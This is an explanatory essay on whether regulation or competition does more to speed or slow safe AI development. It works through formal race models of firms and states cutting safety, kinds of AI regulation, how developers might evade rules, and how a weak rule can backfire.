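# Does regulation or competition do more to slow or speed up safe AI development?

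## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Regulation and competition both affect how fast these developers move and how much care they take. Regulation imposes duties and limits that a government can enforce. Companies compete for customers, staff and investment, while countries compete for economic and military advantage. People who want AI to be safe disagree about which pressure helps and which hurts. Some think rules delay safe AI because developers respond by hiding their work or moving it. Others think the race to be first leads developers to neglect safety, and that only a rule that binds every competitor can change that.

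The phrase "slowing down safe AI" combines two kinds of progress that can speed up or slow down separately. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety work is the research, testing and safeguards that make them less likely to cause serious harm. A law might slow capability research and barely affect safety work, or do the opposite, so we can't tell much about whether a rule makes anyone safer just from hearing that it "slows AI down".

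### The safety margin

The safety margin is the time between the date when the methods for making a system safe are ready and the date when a developer builds that system. If the system comes first, the margin is negative. In symbols,

$$M = T_{\text{system}} - T_{\text{safety}}$$

and a rule or a race changes the margin by

$$\Delta M = \Delta T_{\text{system}} - \Delta T_{\text{safety}}.$$

So a rule widens the margin whenever it delays the system by more than it delays the safety methods.

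In this invented example, two companies are working toward the same dangerous level of capability. The careful one will reach it in January 2030 and its less careful rival in April 2030. The methods for keeping such a system under control will be ready in July 2030, so the margin is minus six months. The table shows the effect of four changes to this starting point.

| Case | First system | Safety methods ready | Safety margin | Earliest safe system |
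|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | January 2030 | July 2030 | −6 months | July 2030 |
| A rule delays both companies by 12 months and safety work by 4 | January 2031 | November 2030 | +2 months | January 2031 |
| A rule delays only the careful company by 12 months, and safety work by 4 | April 2030 | November 2030 | −7 months | November 2030 |
| A race brings the system forward by 9 months and safety work by 3 | April 2029 | April 2030 | −12 months | April 2030 |
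| A race brings the system forward by 3 months and safety work by 9 | October 2029 | October 2029 | 0 months | October 2029 |

The rule widens the margin by eight months if it covers both companies, but shrinks it by one month if it covers only the careful company. In the second case, the rival arrives first, so the dangerous system comes only three months later than it would without the rule, while safety work is delayed by four months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly models two competing firms, defining the capability frontier as the higher of their capabilities, and a pause by one firm does nothing to hold back the other. The margin also doesn't account for the possibility that the less careful company may not use the safety methods even once they exist.

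The last column explains much of the misunderstanding between the two sides of this debate. The rule on both companies pushes the earliest safe system back by six months, so critics are right that it delays safe AI. Supporters are also right that it makes development safer, because it removes the half-year in which a dangerous system exists and nobody knows how to control it. The delay does do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions a father who died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived.

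A rule aimed at capabilities can also hold up safety work, because some of that work needs capable systems to study. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people very effectively, but that researchers can now learn from today's models. He has an interest in that conclusion because his company sells such models, but the reasoning seems sound. It also explains how a race could speed up safety work, by producing capable models sooner.

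The margin is a simplification, since real developers build a long series of systems and not a single one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) handles the series by comparing two intervals. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), $\tau_{\text{AI}}$ is the typical time between important capability changes reaching users, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time it takes to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When $\tau_{\text{AI}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$, changes arrive faster than anyone can answer them. That alone does not prove danger. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the system back until better controls are ready. Nor does it prove that things are getting worse, which would require capability to grow faster than control:

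$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt}.$$

A harder problem is telling safety work from capability research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging a safety method by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capability. Its example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to detect unusual inputs. More accurate models tend to be better at this, but researchers can also improve it without raising accuracy, and only that kind of improvement is clearly a gain for safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) calls gains in safety relative to capability "differential safety progress" and warns that many safety tests may partly measure capability. It recommends that people who create new safety tests report how closely the scores track general capability. A developer can present ordinary capability gains as safety gains, and a regulator who only counts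 money spent on "safety" might not notice.

### Races between companies and races between states

In an arms-race dynamic, each developer or state speeds up because it fears that a rival will develop the technology first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines the dynamic as developers or "state-like actors" hurrying to build and use AI for economic or strategic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

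Not all competition between companies is a race of this kind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) says commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Most people who worry about racing would accept all of that, but they worry about winner-take-all competition, in which whoever arrives first gets most of the reward. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares it to a patent race, where a firm that finishes a close second may gain little from its work.

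Winner-take-all competition can become a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower their safety standards so as not to fall behind. If one company cuts its spending on testing and security and moves faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, so they cut too. In the outcome *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes, every company invests less in safety than it would like and none has gained on the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the incentive to cut safety with two numbers. Safe developers pay a cost $c > 0$ at each step and advance at speed 1, while unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance at a speed $s > 1$.

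This argument depends on an assumption stated in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that safety spending may help a company move faster, but less than other uses of the same money would. If customers strongly preferred safer products, the assumption might fail, and the downward pressure on safety would weaken or reverse. People who hope for a reversal call it a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's good safety practices to win staff, customers and trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

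Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by abandoning clinical trials. The most plausible reason, according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, is that older industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and lost customers. When harm falls on people other than the one who causes it, economists call it an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI companies. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. The rest, which falls on everyone else, is the hazard externality, and a company that considers only its own interest will ignore it.

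Two remedies follow. One is unilateral restraint, in which a single developer slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals remain unrestricted. The other is a common rule, a limit or duty that binds every competitor at once. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, unilateral restraint achieves much less than a common rule because the remaining companies have just as much to gain from hurrying.

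Countries face a similar race with larger stakes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each has a reason to race, because the loser risks subordination to the winner, and a reason to pause, because an uncontrolled system would harm both. In the model, safety measures such as checks and staged releases lower the risk but also slow the country that adopts them. A government could impose the same measures on all the companies under it, but countries have no such authority above them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as its main reservation about using regulation to stop races to the bottom.

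### What "regulation" covers

People who argue for or against "regulation" often have different laws in mind. Six kinds of law matter for this question, and they affect the safety margin in different ways.

Disclosure duties require a developer to tell the public or an agency what it is doing. Anthropic has proposed requiring a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such duties hardly slow developers. If they help, it is by letting outsiders see a problem in time to act on it.

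Testing and audit rules go further by bringing in an outside examiner, who may visit once or may be an embedded evaluator with ongoing, employee-like access to the developer. Bank supervisors already work this way in some countries. One known weakness is that companies may shop around for the most lenient auditor. To prevent this, Anthropic's proposal would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies.

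A licence reverses the burden of proof, because the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a system. A power to block risky models, which Anthropic's proposal also includes, has nearly the same effect. Licensing can delay capabilities considerably, and it can also delay safety work if researchers must wait for access to the new system.

Limits on speed aim directly at the margin. They are meant to achieve pacing, which is deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes one version, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

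Bans forbid a kind of system or work outright. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Export controls restrict what domestic companies may supply to other countries, usually to slow foreign rivals. They can also push a domestic company to be more careful. In 2026, the United States lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards, according to a news video accompanying Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026).

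A voluntary promise belongs to none of these kinds. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it industry self-regulation, and President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks such a promise may lose some reputation, but it breaks no law.

### Four positions and three disputes

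Four positions dominate the debate.

1. Rules drive AI developers to hide, relocate or work around them, so regulation delays safe AI.
2. The race to be first makes developers cut safety, and only a common rule can stop it.
3. Careful developers should compete and stay in the lead, where they can set the standards that others copy and keep less careful rivals from getting there first.
4. Open publication, which means releasing research findings, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to use, can change developers' incentives without bans, and so can funding from outside the industry.

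Someone can hold more than one of these positions. Amodei, for example, defends both careful leadership and binding rules. But the positions differ on three questions of fact, and evidence can help answer each one.

The case for a common rule holds only if competition has greatly reduced safety. If companies have mostly kept up their testing under pressure, or if rivalry has led them to copy each other's safeguards, the case for careful leadership looks much stronger. The models described above cannot settle whether competition has reduced safety, because they start from the assumption that skipping safety work speeds up development.

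Developers evade a rule when they escape its purpose by hiding work, moving it to another jurisdiction or redesigning it to fall outside the rule. People evade nearly every law to some extent, so the existence of evasion is only weak evidence against regulation. The effect depends on who evades. In the invented case, if the less careful company evades the rule and the careful one complies, the margin falls from plus two months to minus seven. The objection to regulation holds only if evasion roughly follows this pattern.

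Foreign rivals can weaken domestic rules, because a developer beyond the reach of domestic law has the same effect on the margin as a domestic one that evades it. How much this matters depends on how far behind the foreign rival is, and on whether governments can agree on limits and check that others keep them. Open publication spreads both safety and capability findings across borders without any treaty.

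As of December 2026, these questions bear on current US politics. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a call for limits that would apply to their own companies. President Trump has played down the need for checks, saying of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Stanton expects stalled legislation to get another chance (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

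## The view that rules drive AI development out of sight or abroad

The claim that restrictions push dangerous research out of sight is older than any of today's frontier developers. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers would give up work on technologies that can copy themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped alert Joy to the danger, shared his worry but argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000) that abandoning whole fields would make things worse by pushing them underground, where work "would continue unimpeded by ethics or regulation". He argued that this would leave the work to less responsible people, such as terrorists.

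Kurzweil argued that a ban on a whole field would not hold. Nanotechnology has no central project that a government could close, because it grows out of a trend toward smaller parts in all of technology, and many groups pursue it for different ends. He also said that giving it up would be "economic suicide" for a company or country with competitors. He added that a ban would harm people such as cancer patients waiting for treatments that depend on the banned research.

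Kurzweil offers only limited support to opponents of AI regulation. He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, and he wanted regulators to oversee the rest. He said that he and Joy disagreed only about how much should be forbidden. He also expected societies to respond far more intensely to a lethal technology than they had to computer viruses, which rarely kill anyone. If he was right, the most dangerous work should be harder to hide than most other work.

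*Accelerating AI* (2010), by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, makes a similar case about AI in particular. McGinnis argues that AI's military advantages will keep countries from giving it up, and that even within one country, stopping individuals from doing research would be very hard. He concludes that regulating the research would empower "the worst nations on earth". He would rather have governments fund AI that does not endanger people. He also thinks the fear of uncontrollable machines is overblown, so a delay would give up a great deal for little added safety.

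The argument about individuals is weaker now, at least for frontier systems. McGinnis points out that a phone in 2010 had a thousand times the computing power of everything at MIT in 1965, and it was easy then to imagine someone building powerful AI at home. Anyone can still do some AI research, but building one of the most capable systems now takes data centres that no ordinary person could afford. The argument still applies to older capabilities, which get cheaper every year. A rule that holds back the frontier may delay a given capability from reaching individuals and small groups by several years, but it probably can't prevent that forever.

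### What each kind of failure needs

"Rules drive AI underground" runs together several mechanisms that depend on quite different facts.

A developer that wants to conceal a whole project has to hide its purchases of chips and electricity, keep its staff quiet and raise money without telling investors much. A small biology laboratory might manage this, but a company with a vast data centre would struggle. Keep the Future Human proposes taking advantage of that by requiring makers of AI hardware to build in controls, so that any tightly connected cluster capable of $10^{18}$ operations per second needs regular permission to keep computing. A cluster at that limit would take more than three years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to register a model. Better algorithms will weaken this protection, because they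 let developers do more with less computing.

However, a developer could keep a dangerous model for its own use, or leave a worrying test result out of a report, without hiding any chips. This seems a more realistic fear than a secret data centre, and counting chips does not address it. An embedded evaluator might help, if the developer gives that person real access.

A company can relocate to avoid strict rules if another country has lighter ones and its business can move there. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes a company weighing the cost of complying against the cost of moving and selling back into the market it left. Large physical assets make moving expensive, while digital products are easy to supply from a distance. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and showed extracts to readers in Europe.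 An AI company could likewise train a model in one country and sell it in another. The host country may encourage this, since it gains jobs and exports while other countries bear much of the harm.

Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider this kind of evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond by extending their laws abroad. After a court decided that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes American companies hand over data wherever they keep it. Frontier developers can't move a data centre, but they can copy a model's weights and build the next data centre elsewhere, so a strict rule is more likely to affect where they expand than to make them leave the data centres they already have. A government can also ban the sale of non-compliant models to its citizens. That works for dangers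 that come from using the product, but it comes too late if the system does harm during training or inside the company.

A developer can also stay where it is and redesign its system to fall outside the rule. Lawmakers usually base a rule's threshold on something they can measure. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, note that the EU's AI Act uses computing operations, that California's SB 1047, which never became law, also used money spent, and that other bills use the number of parameters in a model. Redesign defeats the rule only if the developer can lower the measured quantity and keep the dangerous capability. If it builds a weaker system to stay under the threshold, the rule has worked. Regulators can make redesign harder by also testing what a model can do, although they then have to decide which tests matter and keep them up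 to date.

Supporters of regulation should worry most about selection, in which careful developers comply and slow down, careless ones do neither, and the careless take the lead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, an essay whose title refers to the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, argues that developers with more capable systems improve them faster, that careful developers move more slowly than reckless ones, and that reckless ones are more likely to kill everybody. So when safety measures are optional, adopting them can give a reckless company the lead. But the essay attributes this to a lack of regulation. A law has the same effect only when it is optional in practice, because careless developers expect to escape detection or face only small penalties. This is a strong reason to enforce the law but a weak reason to have none.

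Finally, by imposing a rule, regulators might lose the goodwill of the researchers whose help they need. Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) warns that measures imposed from outside can provoke resistance. Such resistance matters most where outsiders can't check the work. An inspector can confirm that a researcher ran the required test, but will find it much harder to tell whether the researcher looked for dangers the test misses. A researcher who resents the rule may do no more than run the test. Resentment seems less likely when people in the field have asked for the rule, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026, although their employees may not feel the same way.

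### When punishing unsafe developers does harm

A rule can do harm even if nobody evades it, by stopping developers from taking risks that are worth taking. Several papers by The Anh Han and co-authors study this using the race model in *To regulate or not*. In the model, skipping safety saves money and raises a developer's speed from 1 to $s$. A developer moving at the safe speed takes $W$ steps to finish the race. The winner gets a prize $B$, and developers who tie share it. Each step also brings a smaller benefit $b$. A developer who is unsafe throughout has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

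In a short race the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way ($B/W \gg b$). Two safe developers then earn about $B/2W$ each per step. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and expect $(1-p_r)sB/2W$ each. The group is better off with everyone safe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Developers don't necessarily end up there, because an unsafe one that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of opponent, safety spreads by itself only when

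$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 50% faster ($s = 1.5$), the two boundaries for the level of danger are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is high enough that developers choose safety without a rule. Between the boundaries, they would all do better by being safe but drift into being unsafe, so a rule can help them. Below 0.33, fast, unsafe development is the better outcome for the group in the model, so a rule against it does harm.

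Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model safe developers that can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, though this also slows the punisher. At intermediate risk, punishment reduces unsafe development, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. At low risk, fast development is the better outcome in the model, and punishment suppresses it if it slows the offender a lot and the punisher little. Rewards, which speed up safe developers, avoid that side effect but usually work less well at intermediate risk. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

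The low-risk result depends on a strange idea of what counts as low. With $s = 1.5$, the model treats a 30% chance of disaster as worth taking. It can do so because "welfare" here means the average payoff of the developers, and a disaster only costs them their winnings. *To regulate or not* gets the same boundaries when the competitors share the loss, but people outside the race still don't count. Suppose a disaster also costs those people an amount $H$. Once their loss is included, safety is better overall when

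$$p_r > \left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If $H$ is nine times the prize, the boundary falls from 33% to about 3%. The warning about suppressed innovation is reasonable for products whose failures mostly hurt the companies that make them, but it is much weaker for systems that could kill people with no stake in the race.

The length of the race matters too. Members of the same group write in The Conversation that reckless developers always won short races in their simulations but often lost long ones. They would regulate short races first, because rules on long ones held back useful work. A regulator would therefore need to know how dangerous a technology is and how soon someone will finish building it, and early on it probably won't know either.

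Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before competing, two developers can agree to be safe. If either refuses, nobody is punished. If both agree and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheat down. In the simulations, openly unsafe developers dominate when the risk is low. Developers who pledge, keep their word and punish cheats dominate at the lower end of the intermediate range, and safe developers who need no pledge take over as the risk rises further. The same arrangement therefore leads to the outcome that is best in the model at each level of risk, and at intermediate risk it often does better than punishment alone.

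This supports voluntary promises only under some conditions. When punishment is weak, some developers in the model pledge and then cheat, and the White House accord of September 2026 carries no legal penalty. In the main version of the model, the successful pledgers also behave unsafely toward anyone who won't sign, so a rival can't win easily by refusing. A company that followed this strategy literally would have to drop its own safeguards whenever a competitor refused to join, which is a bad plan if the danger is serious.

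All of these results assume that every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. Unsafe behaviour is much less common in these races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on an influential minority whose behaviour others copy. That would make evasion by minor developers less worrying, but it wouldn't stop a capable developer that has no interest in copying anyone.

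### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

The Han models concern whether a rule is too strict. Laufer and colleagues show that a rule can also fail by being too weak, if it applies to the wrong company. In their game, a general developer first builds a model and brings its safety up to a level $\beta_0$, at a cost of $c_0\beta_0^2$. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and can raise its safety to $\beta_1$ at a cost of $c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$. The finished product earns $r\beta_1$, of which the general developer gets a share $\delta$ and the specialist gets the rest.

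With no rule, each company spends on safety until a little more would cost it more than it earns. The final level is

$$\beta_1^A = \frac{\delta r}{2c_0} + \frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}.$$

Now suppose the law sets a minimum $\theta_D$ for the specialist only. The general developer knows that the specialist has to reach this level whatever happens, so it can cut its own effort and leave the specialist to make up the difference. It only has to do enough that the specialist doesn't lose money and walk away. So it picks the lowest $\beta_0$, zero if possible, at which the specialist's cost is no more than its share of the revenue:

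$$c_1(\theta_D-\beta_0)^2 \le (1-\delta)r\theta_D.$$

The rule backfires exactly when the minimum is below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway ($\theta_D < \beta_1^A$) and the general developer makes more money by cutting its effort than by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

The table sets $r = c_0 = c_1 = 1$ and splits the revenue equally.

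| Minimum standard | General developer's safety level | Final safety level | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the general developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

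A minimum of 0.49 is below the product's existing level of safety, yet it leads the general developer to stop spending on safety altogether. The specialist loses nearly all its profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe. With a minimum of 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the general developer earns more by carrying on as before. The dangerous minimums are therefore those just under what companies already do, and a cautious legislature that bases a law on existing practice could easily choose one.

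Setting a minimum for each company avoids this, as the last row shows. Safety doubles and both companies make more money. They can't achieve this with a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would save money by doing less than it had agreed. The law makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they were weak and fell mainly on the specialist, while rules that fell about equally on both companies could benefit both.

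In an essay for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer writes that the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The model also does not show that every modest rule backfires. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* favours an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. It expects weak rules to do little about the danger of AI with the wrong goals, but still to help slightly.

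The backfire also depends on customers paying for safety. In the model, the general developer spends money on safety before there is a law because a safer product earns more. It also has no rival trying to release a product first. If a race had already driven its safety spending to zero, it would have nothing to cut in response to a weak rule on the specialist.

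## How a winner-take-all race trades safety for speed

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a developer is either safe or unsafe. Real developers can also cut safety partially, for example by dropping a week of testing or releasing a model with one known weakness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to the bottom in which teams can cut safety by any amount, and several later race models extend it or respond to it.

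### The basic model

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability $c$, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

$$\text{score} = c - s,$$

and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The other teams' precautions have no effect on the danger, because those teams never finish.

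A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its system works, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing to a rival. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Two companies on friendly terms can still have high enmity in this sense if whoever comes second earns nothing.

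Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead in capability corresponds to a certain amount of safety. For example, if complete precautions, which score 1 on this scale, would slow a team by ten months, a lead of 0.3 is a lead of three months.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by $\Delta$, and suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect $(1-e)s$. To win instead, it has to make up the whole lead by taking fewer precautions. Its own safety must then be below $s-\Delta$, and that is also the most it can expect to get. So it lets the leader win as long as

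$$(1-e)s \ge s-\Delta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, this maximum rises to 0.6. The laggard could then win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it already expects a payoff of 0.3 (half of 0.6) by staying behind, so it has nothing to gain. The table gives the leader's safety for other leads.

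| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, two equally capable teams take no precautions and make disaster certain, even though they barely mind losing to each other. This result is hard to believe, but it happens because the slightest advantage in score guarantees a win, so a team that is level with its rival can always gain by cutting its precautions a little more.

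We can also use the model to compare a rule for both teams with a rule for one. If the lead is still 0.3 and a law requires both teams to keep safety at 0.7 or above, the leader can choose complete safety and still finish first. If the law covers only the leader, the laggard wins with safety of just under 0.4. At enmity 0.5 that is worse than having no law, because the leader would have won with safety of 0.6. At enmity 1 it is slightly better, because without the law the leader would have gone down to 0.3. So a rule for only the leader can help when enmity is high enough, but far less than a rule for both teams.

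### More teams, and teams that know more

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that teams differ a lot in ability compared with what they can gain by skimping on safety. With $n$ teams, the average gap between the best two is $\mu/(n+1)$. If every team knows every other's capability and $\mu$ is no greater than $e$, average safety is therefore

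$$\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they crowd the field and shrink the typical lead.

Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, behave differently. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $es$ more to it than losing. The cut also has a cost, because the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases and now runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of ruining its own victory. The gain and the cost balance when

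$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again with a maximum of 1. The assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had and not how hard the problem was.

This table applies their formulas to a case with $\mu = 2$.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
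|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The percentages are chances of disaster. The risk is always lowest when teams have no idea where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just spoil a victory they would have had anyway. The other two rows differ because of who takes the risks. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

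Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams makes a low-capability team less likely to win. At $\mu = 4$ and enmity 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When both $\mu$ and enmity are low, open information can be safer than private information.

Still, the general result complicates the case for disclosure duties. If developers learn from one another's published reports that the race is close, they might cut more corners. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from people knowing something true.

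### What happens when luck matters

The warning about information turns out to depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop it. In their model two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the one with the better score only has a better chance:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i)+\exp(m k_j)}, \qquad k = c - s.$$

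The number $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. A competitor whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57% of the time when $m$ is 1, and 95% of the time when $m$ is 10. As $m$ grows without limit, the formula for known capabilities turns back into $\Delta/e$.

This repairs the unbelievable top row of the earlier table. Suppose two equally capable states have the same safety $s$. A state that cuts its safety by $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $m\varepsilon/4$, and winning is worth $es$ more than losing. The cut costs it $\varepsilon$ in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance when

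$$\frac{m}{4}es = \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s = \frac{2}{me}.$$

At the highest enmity, equal rivals choose safety of 0.2 if $m$ is 10 and 0.5 if $m$ is 4. If $m$ is 2 or less, they take complete precautions. A close race between bitter rivals therefore lowers safety only if they also believe that a small gain in speed will decide the outcome.

Revealing rivals' capabilities now has two opposing effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, since the laggard sees little point in taking risks, while those that find they are closely matched cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation comparing the cases, with enmity set at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when $m$ is above 6 and safer when $m$ is below 6.

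So a disclosure duty might calm a race early on but intensify it near the end. The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and they spent heavily on speed. AI has probably moved in the same direction since 2013, because developers now have a much better idea of how much they will gain from extra computing power. If so, now is a worse time to publish exact rankings, but developers could still report accidents and safety tests, which needn't reveal how close the race is.

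Emery-Xu and colleagues also match four episodes to the model. In the missile race of the late 1950s, for example, the United States built quickly because it privately believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. This fits the model, but the four episodes illustrate the theory more than they test it, because they were chosen to cover each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. The missile case also shows a state building faster, which isn't quite the same as taking fewer precautions.

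In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Another of their versions makes the loser's experiments dangerous too, and both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while part of the benefit depends on what its rival does. This version seems closer to AI, since a company that finishes second still trains and sells powerful systems.

### How far firms go before they stop

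At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that all want to stop might fail to do so.

In this model, firms choose how far to advance their technology rather than how many precautions to take. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced system determines the level of danger, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and both keep earning from what they have built.

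A firm deciding whether to develop the technology a little further compares the percentage by which its profit would grow with the chance of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they will take the technology at least as far as a firm with no active rival would. They will go no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival wasn't advancing, a belief that exaggerates the reward for moving ahead. At that upper limit, either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and find that it isn't worth continuing alone.

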